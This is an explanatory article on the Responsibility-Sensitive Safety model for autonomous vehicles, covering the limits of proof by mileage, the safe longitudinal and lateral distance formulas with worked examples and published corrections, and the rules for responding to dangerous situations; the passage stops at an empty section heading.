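# Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: Rules That Define a Safe Set for Autonomous Vehicles and Robots

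## What problem was responsibility-sensitive safety made to solve?

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical driving rules for automated vehicles. The rules define how much distance a vehicle must keep from other road users, what it must do once that distance has become too small, and who is responsible if a collision follows. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, three researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, published the model in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wrote that the industry was heading for a "winter" like the one that followed the overblown promises of early AI research, because nobody could guarantee that the cars were safe and the engineering cost too much to spread to millions of vehicles. They developed RSS to address the lack of a safety guarantee.

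An automated vehicle works in three stages. Sensing turns signals from cameras and other instruments into a description of the surroundings. Planning uses that description to make a decision, such as changing lanes or overtaking another car. Acting carries out the decision through the steering, motor and brakes. RSS concerns planning, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered the hardest stage to check. Control theory already handles the acting stage well. Engineers can check sensing offline by comparing the system's detections with a large set of labelled recordings, and they can use two independent subsystems to detect each object. Recordings are much less useful for checking planning, because other drivers react to what the car does. If the car under test changes lanes and the car in the recording did not, engineers cannot tell from the recording whether the driver behind would have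 braked.

A vehicle can be unsafe because something in it breaks, such as when a chip fails or a bug crashes the program. Engineers call protection against this functional safety, and the car industry has had a standard for it, ISO 26262, since before RSS. But a car in which every part works can still drive into a wall because its program made a bad decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call protection against bad decisions nominal safety, and in 2017 they could cite no standard for it.

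A later standard, ISO 21448, partly addresses this. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), it requires a manufacturer to look for hazards in the way the system is meant to work, decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and then show that the system stays below that level. The standard does not define a safe driving decision, and manufacturers usually show that the remaining risk is low enough by driving a great many miles.

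### The case against proving safety by mileage

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that fatal crashes are too rare to show that an autonomous car is safe by driving it, counting its crashes, and comparing the count with that of human drivers. They estimated the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. At an average of 30 miles per hour, a million hours is 30 million miles, which would only support a claim that the car is as safe as a human driver. They assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, with one fatality in a billion hours, or 30 billion miles.

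A short lemma supports this. Let p be the probability of an accident in one hour, with p below 0.1, and suppose that testers drive m = 1/p independent hours. The chance that they see no accident is (1 − p)ᵐ. For small x, 1 − x is at least e⁻²ˣ, so this chance is at least e⁻²ᵖᵐ = e⁻², or about 13.5%. For the tiny probabilities at issue here, it is close to 1/e, or about 37%. A car that kills someone once in a million hours therefore has a better than one in three chance of finishing a million-hour test with a clean record, and the testers could not tell it from a car that never crashes. Reducing the chance of such a false pass to 5% takes about three times as many hours.

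Kalra and Paddock had made the same general point a year earlier in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. It concluded that demonstrating reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Smith (2018) quoted one of the report's figures in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, a message to a system safety mailing list. To show with 95% confidence that they match the human fatality rate, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

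Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also argued that a company can collect the miles on empty roads, where little tests the car's judgement. They added that if one line of the planning software changes, the count has to start again, because the change may have introduced a failure that the earlier miles would not have shown.

The human rate is a round figure and probably too high. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which at 30 miles per hour is about one death in three million hours. This lower rate strengthens the authors' argument, because rarer events take longer to measure. The factor of a thousand has much weaker support. The authors justify it by analogy to airbags and aviation, noting that the chance of a wing coming off in mid-air is one in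 a billion. Without that factor, the 30 billion miles would fall to a distance that a large fleet can cover.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputed the claim that billions of miles are needed. Using real crash data, Young calculated that fleets in California, the United States and China would typically need only millions of miles to meet a "Vision Zero" criterion for fatal crashes with 95% confidence. The figure for Sweden, where human drivers already have very few fatal crashes, was 1.9 billion miles. Young and RAND may differ more in their targets than in their arithmetic. RAND's figure of 275 million miles is also in the millions, and the total tends to reach the billions when a fleet must be shown to be safer than human drivers.

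Since then, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has reported 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. So mileage has been good evidence for injuries, which are common enough to count, and the 2017 verdict that such attempts were "naive at best" looks too harsh.

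The objection still holds for deaths. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, and its 271 million miles are less than 1% of 30 billion. Software changes also remain a problem. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them up would weaken the statistics, and it uses separate evaluations to decide whether a new release is ready for the road. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that such comparisons are only possible for operators that publish their mileage. The evidence also comes only after the cars are on the road, too late to help decide whether to allow them there.

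Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were equally critical of the other methods in use in 2017. Some companies counted disengagements, when a human safety driver has to take over. These happen more often than crashes and are easier to count, but a car on quiet streets will have few of them, and near misses may be a poor guide to the rare, difficult cases. Other companies tested their cars against a catalogue of scenarios, but engineers might tune a car to pass those scenarios.

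Simulation looks more promising because a computer can run billions of miles, but a simulator that is accurate for one version of the software may be wrong about the next. Suppose a simulator reproduces one version's accident rate to within one in a billion. Engineers then write a new version that, once in a hundred million times, makes an odd move that confuses human drivers. The old version never made that move, so nobody had reason to check how the simulated drivers respond to it. Eight years later, Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing road testing and found that all of them had shortcomings and none could fully replace it.

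### From absolute safety to reasonable care

Statistics cannot settle the matter, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that it is also impossible to prove that a car will never be in an accident. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. A car in the middle lane of a highway, with other cars in front, behind and on both sides, has no absolutely safe action, because any of those cars could swerve or brake into it and it has nowhere to go. Any highway with more than two lanes will produce such positions, so a car that had to avoid them would have to stay parked.

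Responsibility-sensitive safety instead aims for a car that never *causes* an accident and is careful enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. Its idea of "careful" comes from tort law, the branch of law that deals with harm done to other people. Under tort law's duty of care, a person must use reasonable care when doing something that could hurt others. The law does not define exactly what that involves, so courts decide case by case, after accidents, and their answers change as social norms change.

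Human drivers manage with this vagueness by making assumptions. A driver following another car allows for the chance that it will brake hard, but not for every physically possible movement, since nobody could drive that way. RSS expresses such assumptions as numerical limits on how fast other road users will go and how sharply they will speed up or brake. Together the limits describe a reasonable worst case, and the vehicle has to be ready for anything within it. The RSS paper rightly calls the result "an interpretation" of the duty of care, since a court could set different limits.

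This interpretation has three aims. The first is soundness, meaning that it should agree with human judgements about who was careless. It should also allow a proof that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules, a result called utopia.

The second aim is usefulness, because a car can be so cautious that it blocks traffic and confuses the people around it. The paper gives the example of a rule that one's own driving must never affect anyone else. A car obeying it could change lanes only when the gap was so large that nobody behind had to adjust, and in heavy traffic it might wait a very long time. Preparing for worse behaviour by others makes the assumptions safer but the driving more timid, so soundness and usefulness conflict.

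The third aim, efficient verification, was supposed to replace the billions of miles. One should be able to prove that a car follows the rules without tracing every possible future. Many sensible-sounding rules can't be verified this way, because a harmless-looking action can lead, much later, to an accident that is the car's own fault. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore built their definitions to suit proof by induction. If the car is safe now and responds as the rules require, it will be safe at the next stage too, so a car that keeps following the rules stays safe.

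Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) concludes that because mathematicians can prove the model correct, testers need only check that the software matches it, and statistics become a "last resort". That is fair for planning, as long as the assumptions about other drivers hold. Sensing still needs data, and the founding paper estimates that this takes about a hundred thousand hours of recorded driving, compared with a billion hours for the mileage approach.

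### The five rules

The model formalises five rules that most drivers would recognise. In plain words, with Mobileye's own examples where they help:

1. Do not hit the car in front. Learners are taught to leave two or three seconds' distance; RSS replaces the habit with a formula.
2. Do not cut in recklessly. A car needs room at its sides as well as ahead, and it has to allow for the way drivers drift a little within their lanes.
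3. Do not insist on your right of way. If another driver runs a stop sign, the automated car must still respond to the danger, even though the other driver was supposed to wait.
4. Be careful where you cannot see well. Near a school, a child may step out from between parked cars.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must. When the car ahead swerves and reveals an object too close to stop for, and the next lane is free, the car behind should swerve as well.

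The first four rules define when a situation is dangerous and the normal response to it. The fifth covers danger that arises too suddenly for that response to be enough.

### Safe sets and learning agents

The idea of a safe set comes from outside traffic law. A state is a snapshot of the road, with the position and speed of everyone on it, and a safe set is a set of states from which a vehicle can avoid collision for all future time, provided the stated assumptions hold. A car five metres behind another at highway speed has not hit anything, but it cannot avoid a crash if the leader brakes hard, so that state lies outside the set. The first public descriptions of RSS used similar language. Engadget's *Intel proposes a mathematical formula for self-driving car safety* reproduced Mobileye's definitions of a "Safe State", in which there is no risk that the vehicle will *cause* an accident,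 and of "Cautious Commands", which keep it in such a state and are the only commands it may issue. Causing no accident is a weaker guarantee than being in none, and this difference comes up repeatedly in arguments about the model.

The other idea is reinforcement learning. A driving policy is the part of the system that turns a description of the surroundings into a driving command, such as how hard to accelerate and steer over the next second. Programmers can write one by hand, or an agent can learn it by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state, picks an action and receives a reward, which might depend on its speed, its comfort and whether it is following the right route. Training favours the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. These are hard to identify, since an action that looks good now may lead to an accident five seconds later. Reinforcement learning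 is also poorly suited to ruling out very rare disasters, because a crash that happens once in a billion hours barely changes the average reward unless the penalty for it is enormous. Every round of training also produces new software, so the mileage problem starts again. Mobileye describes RSS as a separate layer from the AI that makes the decisions, which means that the safety rules can stay fixed while the policy keeps learning.

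## How is the safe following distance calculated?

To avoid hitting the car in front, a car needs a minimum safe distance to compare with the actual gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define what makes a distance safe, then calculate the smallest distance that meets the definition.

Their Definition 1 concerns two cars driving in the same direction, one behind the other. The distance between them is safe if the rear car avoids a collision even when all of this happens:

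- The front car suddenly brakes, at any rate up to a_max,brake, until it stops.
- The rear car does not react during the response time ρ and may even speed up, at any rate up to a_max,accel.
- The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least a_min,brake until it stops.

The rear car must allow for the car ahead braking as hard as a_max,brake, and must itself brake at a rate of at least a_min,brake in response. Both rates are positive and measured in metres per second squared (m/s²).

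The calculation includes acceleration by the rear car towards a braking car because the rear car may already have been accelerating when the front car began to brake, and may keep accelerating until its response time is over.

### From the definition to a formula

The rest of the calculation uses two formulas from school physics. A car that starts at speed v and accelerates steadily at a rate a travels a distance of vt + ½at² in time t. A car that brakes steadily from speed v at a rate b stops after a distance of v²/(2b).

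The definition covers many possible behaviours, but only the worst case needs to be checked. In the worst case, the front car brakes at a_max,brake from the first instant, while the rear car accelerates at a_max,accel for the whole response time and then brakes at only a_min,brake. With any milder behaviour, the front car would be at least as far ahead at every moment and the rear car at least as far back, so a gap that is long enough in the worst case is long enough for every behaviour the definition covers.

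Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars at the start. In the worst case:

- The rear car covers v_r·ρ + ½·a_max,accel·ρ² during the response time, and its speed rises to v_r + ρ·a_max,accel.
- The rear car then needs (v_r + ρ·a_max,accel)² / (2·a_min,brake) to stop from that higher speed.
- The front car travels v_f² / (2·a_max,brake) before it stops.

The rear car can use up the original gap and the front car's braking distance, but no more. The smallest safe gap is therefore everything the rear car travels minus everything the front car travels. This is Lemma 2 of the paper:

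d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_max,accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_max,accel)² / (2·a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2·a_max,brake)}

The formula includes the zero because the rest of it can come out negative when the front car is much faster. A gap cannot be negative, so in that case any gap counts as safe.

A car can check this condition using the current gap and the two speeds, since the other four quantities stay constant. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a logician's introduction to the model, Hasuo (2022) considers it crucial that the rules reduce a question about future safety to one the car can answer now.

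The first published version of the formula contained a small mistake, which Thusitha Parakrama of the parts company Mobis pointed out on LinkedIn, according to *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018). The original proof had the rear car travelling for the whole response time at the highest speed it reaches in that time, although it only reaches that speed at the end. This made the distance longer than necessary, and therefore still safe, by ½·a_max,accel·ρ². The later version of the paper corrects the mistake.

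Braun also objected to how the first version handled vehicle lengths. It subtracted the average of the two lengths, which for a 20-metre truck and a 4-metre car would put the starting point for the measurement in the middle of the truck. Measuring from the front bumper of the rear vehicle to the back bumper of the front one is simpler. With that measurement, two cars that start exactly d_min apart end up touching in the worst case, so Braun suggested adding a margin that lawmakers could set. Intel's *ad::rss::world::RssDynamics Struct Reference*, which documents part of an open-source library for RSS, lists a setting for such a margin, with a default value of zero.

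### A worked example

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The response time is 0.5 seconds, a_max,accel is 2 m/s², a_min,brake is 4 m/s² and a_max,brake is 8 m/s². These values are only examples, since it is up to regulators and industry to choose the real ones.

During the response time, the rear car covers 10 metres at its original speed and another 0.25 metres because it is accelerating. It is then travelling at 21 m/s and needs 21²/8, or about 55.1 metres, to stop. That makes 65.4 metres in all. The front car stops after 20²/16, or 25 metres. The safe distance is the difference, about 40.4 metres.

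At 20 m/s this distance is almost exactly two seconds of travel, which matches the "Two Second Rule" for human drivers that Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* mentions alongside the formula. The two agree this closely only at that speed, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With the same limits, the formula requires 1.4 seconds at 10 m/s and 2.6 seconds at 30 m/s, so the human rule leaves more distance than necessary in town and too little on a motorway.

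The table changes one thing at a time and leaves everything else as in the example.

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 0.3 s | 34.1 m |
| Response time of 1 s | 56.5 m |
| No acceleration during the response time | 35.0 m |
| Rear car must brake at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Front car is driving at only 10 m/s | 59.1 m |
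| Both cars are driving at 10 m/s | 14.1 m |
| Both cars are driving at 30 m/s | 79.1 m |

Doubling the response time to one second adds 16.1 metres to the safe distance. The car travels 10 of those metres in the extra half second, and most of the rest is the extra distance it needs to brake from a higher speed. The rear car's braking rate matters even more. Requiring 6 m/s² instead of 4 cuts the safe distance by almost half.

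The assumed acceleration adds only about five metres here, but it adds much more when the response time is long. Intel's *Parameter Discussion* considers two cars at 50 km/h with a response time of two seconds and the same braking rates as above. They need a gap of about 40 metres without acceleration and about 80 metres with an acceleration of about 4 m/s². Intel's library therefore lets users cap the speed a car is assumed to reach during the response time, for instance at the local speed limit. A car already driving at the limit would then need only about 40 metres.

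Intel considered dropping the acceleration term whenever the car's software has no plan to speed up, but decided against it. A car can gain speed without a command from its software, for example on a downhill slope, and the library would have to handle every such case. If the formula became a legal requirement, the car would also have to keep the full distance whether or not its software planned to speed up.

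Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving*, offer a compromise. In place of a constant maximum acceleration, they use any function of time that the car's actual acceleration is sure to stay below. Let H₁ be the speed that a car following this function would gain during the response time, and H₂ the extra distance that it would cover. The formula becomes:

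d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + H₂ + (v_r + H₁)² / (2·a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2·a_max,brake)}

With constant acceleration, H₁ is ρ·a_max,accel and H₂ is ½·a_max,accel·ρ², which gives Lemma 2 again. Any valid bound gives a safe distance, which is shorter when the bound is tighter. Using bounds avoids having to predict exactly what a complicated controller will do. Intel's concern about slopes remains, because the bound must also include unintended acceleration.

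In one row, the front car stops instantly. No brakes can do this, and Hasuo excludes such events from the model, giving the example of a car hit by a comet. But on real roads, a car that runs into a stationary truck also stops almost at once. In the worked example, a car following at 40.4 metres and braking at only 4 m/s² would then hit the wreck at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. If it braked at 8 m/s², it would stop with about two and a half metres to spare. The rules set only a minimum for braking, so a car with good brakes can brake harder than the formula requires.

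### When the rear car has the better brakes

Lemma 2 compares only where the two cars stop. In general, this doesn't rule out a collision, because the cars could collide before stopping even if their calculated stopping points are in the right order. The comparison is enough as long as a_min,brake is no greater than a_max,brake, because the front car then brakes at least as hard as the rear one in the worst case.

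This follows from how the closing speed, which is the rear car's speed minus the front car's, changes over time. It rises during the response time, because the rear car is accelerating and the front car is braking. While both cars brake, it cannot fall, because the front car loses speed at least as fast as the rear car. After the front car has stopped, the rear car keeps closing in until it stops too. The gap may therefore grow at first, but once it starts to shrink, it never grows again. It must be smallest at either the start or the end, so only those two moments need checking. Hasuo proves this by sorting the possible speed curves into four cases, and calls the assumption that the front car brakes at least as hard as the rear car "crucial".

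If the rear car brakes harder than the front car, the closing speed falls while both are braking. The gap can shrink until the two speeds are equal, then widen before either car has stopped.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the response time is zero. The rear car is driving at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², so it stops after 25 metres. The front car is driving at 15 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², so it stops after 28.1 metres. Because the rear car stops in less distance, Lemma 2 gives a safe distance of zero. But after 1.25 seconds, when both cars have slowed to 10 m/s, the rear car has covered 18.75 metres and the front car only 15.6, so the gap has shrunk by 3.1 metres. If the cars had started two metres apart, which is safe under Lemma 2, they would have collided after half a second, at a low closing speed of 3 m/s.

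Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) modelled the braking process in detail and described this gap in the formula in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. They proposed an extra formula for cases in which the rear car has the better brakes and is still faster at the end of the response time. Koopman and Osyk worked at the safety company Edge Case Research and Weast at Intel, and the paper came out of a joint project to check and improve RSS.

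Sidorenko and colleagues showed that these two conditions are not enough. The rear car must also be due to stop no later than the front car. Otherwise the gap is still shrinking when the rear car comes to rest, and Lemma 2 gives the right answer after all. When all three conditions hold, the safe distance is:

d_min = max{0, (v_r − v_f)·ρ + ½·(a_max,accel + a_max,brake)·ρ² + (closing speed at time ρ)² / (2·(a_min,brake − a_max,brake))}

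The terms containing ρ give the change in the gap during the response time. The fraction is how much more the gap shrinks before the speeds match. In the example above, the fraction is 5²/8, which gives the same 3.1 metres.

Sidorenko and colleagues illustrate the difference with a front car at 18 m/s and a rear car at 15 m/s that accelerates at 3 m/s² until it responds. For response times between about 0.45 and 1.3 seconds, Lemma 2 gives too short a distance. Their figures are consistent with braking rates of 4 m/s² for the front car and 6 m/s² for the rear car. With those rates and a response time of one second, Lemma 2 gives 3.0 metres, but the cars need 4.5. With a response time of two seconds, Koopman and colleagues' formula gives 38.2 metres, although 32.2 are enough.

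Only the shortcut fails here. Definition 1 still holds because it requires that there be no collision at any point. *Vision Zero* (2019) restates the definition for any pair of braking profiles, which are curves that give each car's speed over time. A distance is safe if the cars follow their profiles to a full stop without colliding. Checking the gap along both entire curves will catch a collision that happens before both cars have stopped, whichever car has the better brakes.

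How much the problem matters in practice depends on what a_min,brake means, and the sources disagree. Hasuo describes it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* describes it as the minimum reasonable braking that a human driver is likely to use. Under either definition, it should be well below the hardest emergency braking of the car ahead, so the condition holds almost automatically. Koopman and colleagues treat it as the rear car's braking capability, and Sidorenko and colleagues use the hardest braking that car can achieve. Under these definitions, a sports car behind a loaded truck can easily violate the condition.

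Intel's library avoids this problem because its suggested values set the same limits for every vehicle, with a_min,brake at 4 m/s² and a_max,brake at 8 m/s². Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization* explains that the library follows the RSS paper's definitions for cars driving in the same direction. It describes no separate formula for a rear car with better brakes, and the suggested values make one unnecessary. A rear car that brakes at 8 m/s² behind a truck that manages only 4 m/s² is still safe, because the car brakes harder than the formula assumes and the truck brakes less hard. For the two cars at 20 and 15 m/s, the shared limits require 35.9 metres even with a response time of zero, more than ten times the distance the cars need.

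Because this margin is wide, engineers who want shorter gaps may replace the shared limits with the real abilities of the two vehicles. The library accepts any values its users supply, so they have to check the condition themselves. Newer variants of the formula need the same check. *VLM-CASE* (2026) links the ego vehicle's braking to the grip of the road surface and adds a margin that grows with speed and disappears in perfect visibility. Apart from that margin, its formula has the same form as Lemma 2, so in general it is reliable only if the assumed braking of the car ahead is at least as hard as the ego vehicle's own.

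A simpler fix avoids the second formula by assuming, whenever the rear car has better brakes, that the front car brakes equally hard. This is safe, but in the example it gives a distance of 10.9 metres when 3.1 would be enough.

### Cars driving towards each other

Definition 2 covers two cars driving toward each other in the same lane, which can happen when a driver overtakes on a two-way road. The distance between them is safe if both cars can accelerate at up to a_max,accel during the response time, then brake to a full stop, and still not collide. The car driving in the wrong direction for its lane must brake at a rate of at least a_min,brake. The car in its correct lane has a lower minimum rate, a_min,brake,correct.

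*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of the rules, notes that the same mathematics also applies when the car ahead is reversing.

Call the car in its correct lane car 1 and the other car 2, and let v₁ and v₂ be their speeds, both counted as positive. After the response time these have risen to v₁,ρ = v₁ + ρ·a_max,accel and v₂,ρ = v₂ + ρ·a_max,accel. Lemma 3 gives the safe distance:

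d_min = ½(v₁ + v₁,ρ)·ρ + v₁,ρ² / (2·a_min,brake,correct) + ½(v₂ + v₂,ρ)·ρ + v₂,ρ² / (2·a_min,brake)

The derivation for cars driving toward each other is easier than for cars that follow each other. Each car's average speed during the response time ρ is halfway between its speeds at the beginning and the end, and multiplying that average by ρ gives the distance covered. Adding the braking distance gives the car's stopping distance. The formula adds the two stopping distances because the cars use up the same stretch of road from opposite ends. The sum cannot be negative, so the formula doesn't need a minimum of zero. The derivation is the same whichever car has the better brakes, because the gap keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped.

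Suppose two cars are driving towards each other at 20 m/s each, with the same limits as before and a_min,brake,correct set to 3 m/s², the value that Intel suggests. The car in its correct lane covers 10.25 metres during the response time and 73.5 metres while braking, or 83.8 metres in all. The other car needs 65.4 metres, as in the earlier example. The safe distance is therefore 149.1 metres, compared with 40.4 metres when one car follows the other at the same speed. If neither oncoming car braked, the gap would shrink by 40 metres every second and close in less than four seconds.

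The gentler braking requirement for the car in its correct lane is a judgement about responsibility. According to Mobileye, one can reasonably expect more moderate braking from a driver who is where they should be, and the driver in the wrong lane has the stronger obligation. To maintain safety, the formula compensates for the weaker braking with a longer distance. If both cars had to brake at 4 m/s², 130.8 metres would be enough. The extra 18.4 metres mainly affect the driver who wants to overtake, who has to wait for a larger gap in the oncoming traffic before pulling out.

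## How do the rules treat lane changes, and what must a vehicle do once it is in danger?

A safe following distance is enough only while every car stays in its lane. Lane changes also require a safe sideways distance and a way to decide which of two cars must act when they get too close. Both depend on a definition of "sideways" that works on curved roads.

### Measuring position from the lane

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat the centre of a lane as a smooth curve made of straight pieces and arcs. They give each point in the lane a longitudinal coordinate, which is its distance along the curve, and a lateral coordinate, which is its offset from the curve as a fraction of the lane's width. The edges of the lane are therefore always at −½ and +½. Each point has exactly one such pair of coordinates if the lane is no wider than half the radius of its tightest bend, which is true of any practical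 road.

These coordinates straighten the road. A car that follows a bend has no lateral speed, even though it is turning. Where a lane widens, a car that keeps to the edge line moves away from the centre, but its lateral coordinate stays at ½, so it has no lateral speed either.

When Intel wrote its open-source library, it found that fractions of a lane are awkward in physics formulas. A sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² is a quarter of a lane width per second squared in a 4-metre lane, but half a lane width per second squared in a 2-metre lane. An acceleration that is constant in metres therefore changes abruptly when the car crosses between lanes of different widths. The library avoids this by merging all the lanes that matter for a given pair of vehicles into one area measured in metres. Where the width or length varies, it uses the worst case, which is safe but can make the car more cautious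 than necessary.

A moving car is always making small steering corrections. If each one counted as movement towards the next lane, cars driving side by side would break the rules all the time. Definition 5 therefore adds a tolerance μ to the measurement of lateral speed, using a band of width μ centred on the car's current lateral position. If the car drifts back across that position before it leaves the band, its "μ-lateral-velocity" is zero. Otherwise, it is the car's average lateral speed on the way to the edge of the band.

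With μ at 10 centimetres, a car that drifts 3 centimetres to the right and comes back has a lateral speed of zero, while one that drifts 5 centimetres in half a second without coming back has a lateral speed of 0.1 m/s. Because the definition depends on what the car does next, it is easier to apply to a recording than to live traffic, where the computer has to estimate the value from the movement so far.

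### The lateral safe distance

Definition 6 applies the idea behind the following distance to sideways movement. The lateral distance between two cars is safe if they would still be at least μ apart after both of them do the following:

- They accelerate towards each other during the response time ρ, at the maximum lateral acceleration a_lat,accel.
- They then brake laterally at the minimum rate a_lat,brake until neither is moving sideways.

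Braking laterally means steering so that the car stops moving sideways. The remaining distance of μ leaves room for each car to wobble by up to μ/2 towards the other.

Let car 1 be on the left and car 2 on the right, and count lateral speeds v₁ and v₂ as positive when a car is moving to the right. In the worst case, these speeds change during the response time to v₁,ρ = v₁ + ρ·a_lat,accel and v₂,ρ = v₂ − ρ·a_lat,accel. Lemma 4 then gives the smallest safe distance between the right side of car 1 and the left side of car 2:

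d_min = μ + max{0, ½(v₁ + v₁,ρ)·ρ + v₁,ρ² / (2·a_lat,brake) − [½(v₂ + v₂,ρ)·ρ − v₂,ρ² / (2·a_lat,brake)]}

Suppose the left car is drifting to the right at 0.5 m/s while the right car does not drift. The response time is 0.5 seconds, a_lat,accel is 0.2 m/s², a_lat,brake is 0.8 m/s² and μ is 0.1 metres. In the worst case, the left car speeds up to 0.6 m/s and covers 0.275 metres during the response time, then another 0.225 metres while braking. The right car could start drifting left and cover about 0.03 metres. Adding the margin μ gives a safe distance of about 0.63 metres. If neither car were drifting, 0.16 metres would be enough.

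The formula is too cautious when a car is moving away quickly, because it squares the speed and so always counts the braking distance as movement towards the other car. If the left car were drifting away at 1.5 m/s, the formula would again give 0.63 metres, although any gap would satisfy Definition 6. Giving the braking distance the same sign as the speed would fix this. Sideways motion is also harder to analyse than motion along the lane, because a car can reverse its lateral direction without stopping. *Slow Down, Move Over* gives this as the reason its computer-checked proofs cover only the longitudinal rules.

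Intel suggests the two acceleration limits and the margin used in the example, and it derived the limits from the width of a lane. A 2-metre car in the middle of a 3-metre lane has half a metre on each side. Intel assumes that human drivers take two seconds to respond. In that time a car accelerating sideways at 0.2 m/s² covers 0.4 metres, and it covers another 0.1 metres while braking, which makes exactly half a metre in total. With a higher limit, two cars driving side by side in neighbouring lanes could be at an unsafe lateral distance. The limit is therefore a poor guide to how sharply people actually steer, and Intel notes that much higher lateral accelerations are physically possible.

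### When a situation becomes dangerous

Two cars can collide only if they are close both longitudinally and laterally, so under Definition 9 a situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. Cars side by side on a motorway have no longitudinal distance between them, and cars in a queue have no lateral distance, but neither situation is dangerous as long as the other distance is safe.

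A car may therefore move into another lane if its longitudinal distances there are safe by the time the lateral ones become too short. At 20 m/s, with the limits from the earlier example, a car needs 40.4 metres in front of it and the same behind, so a 5-metre car needs a gap of about 86 metres. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, acknowledges that the manoeuvres people use to make space in traffic are "often provably unsafe", although they mostly end without a crash. A car that follows the rules has to wait for a gap, or move close to the lane line in case somebody makes room.

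Once a situation is dangerous, the response depends on which distance became unsafe last. For each direction, one looks back to the moment when the current unsafe period began. The later of these two moments is the danger threshold time:

t_b = max{t_b,long, t_b,lat}

The cars must respond laterally if the lateral distance became unsafe last, and longitudinally if the longitudinal distance did, because the distance that was safe until a moment ago still leaves enough room for a response. For example, when one of two cars driving side by side starts to drift toward the other, they have been too close longitudinally for some time, and braking may not separate them before they touch, but there is still enough lateral room to stop the drift.

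If the longitudinal and lateral distances become unsafe at the same instant, the original definition requires both responses. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) uses only the longitudinal response in that case. For each pair of vehicles, Intel's library stores the last state that was not dangerous and checks which distance was still safe then.

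When a driver overtakes on a two-way road, what each car must do depends on whether the longitudinal or the lateral distance becomes unsafe last. Two cars approaching each other at 20 m/s need 149 metres between them. If the overtaking car pulls out with only 100 metres left, the longitudinal distance is already unsafe, so the lateral distance becomes unsafe last. The overtaking car must stop moving sideways, and the oncoming car, which is driving straight, has no lateral movement to stop. If the overtaking car pulls out at 200 metres and stays in the wrong lane, the longitudinal distance becomes unsafe last, and both cars must brake. Mobileye concludes that the overtaking driver alone is to blame for a crash in the 100-metre case, while both drivers are responsible in the 200-metre case if neither brakes.

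Whether a situation is dangerous also depends on the car's response time. Dehler and colleagues studied cars that can offload some planning to a remote server, which saves energy and computing power but slows their response. They call a situation "guarded" if it would be dangerous with the server's response time but is still safe with the car's own computer, even counting the time needed to switch back. In a guarded situation, the car may keep using the server but must prepare its own computer to take over.

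### The proper response

The proper response limits what each car may do from the danger threshold time onwards. The table gives these limits for cars driving one behind the other, towards each other, or side by side.

| Car | During the response time | After the response time |
|---|---|---|
| Follower | May accelerate at up to a_max,accel | Must brake at a_min,brake or more until the distance is safe or it has stopped |
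| Leader | May brake at up to a_max,brake | May brake at up to a_max,brake |
| Oncoming car in its correct lane | May accelerate at up to a_max,accel | Must brake at a_min,brake,correct or more until it stops |
| Oncoming car in the wrong lane | May accelerate at up to a_max,accel | Must brake at a_min,brake or more until it stops |
| Either of two cars side by side | May accelerate laterally at up to a_lat,accel | Must brake laterally at a_lat,brake or more until its lateral speed is zero, then must not move towards the other car |

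Cars have this much freedom during the response time because the safe distances already allow for the worst use of it. After that, the response can be abrupt, because a follower one centimetre too close has to brake just as hard as one ten metres too close. Hasuo notes that such responses can be quite harsh on comfort and fuel consumption, so a good driving policy will avoid triggering them where possible. A follower that has stopped must not set off again while the situation is still dangerous.

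A car does not have to speed up to get away from another closing in from behind, although this might sometimes help. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left out this duty because it could conflict with others, for example if a car had to accelerate because of the car behind and brake because of the car in front. Without this duty, a car can work out its response to each road user separately and then obey the strictest limit.

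When cars are side by side, the required response limits only their lateral movement, so they may speed up or slow down freely. A real car cannot switch instantly from braking laterally at 0.8 m/s² to driving straight, so the rules accept any way of stopping the drift that covers no more sideways distance than this ideal braking would. For example, a car may steer back more firmly at first and then ease off.

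### A reckless cut-in, second by second

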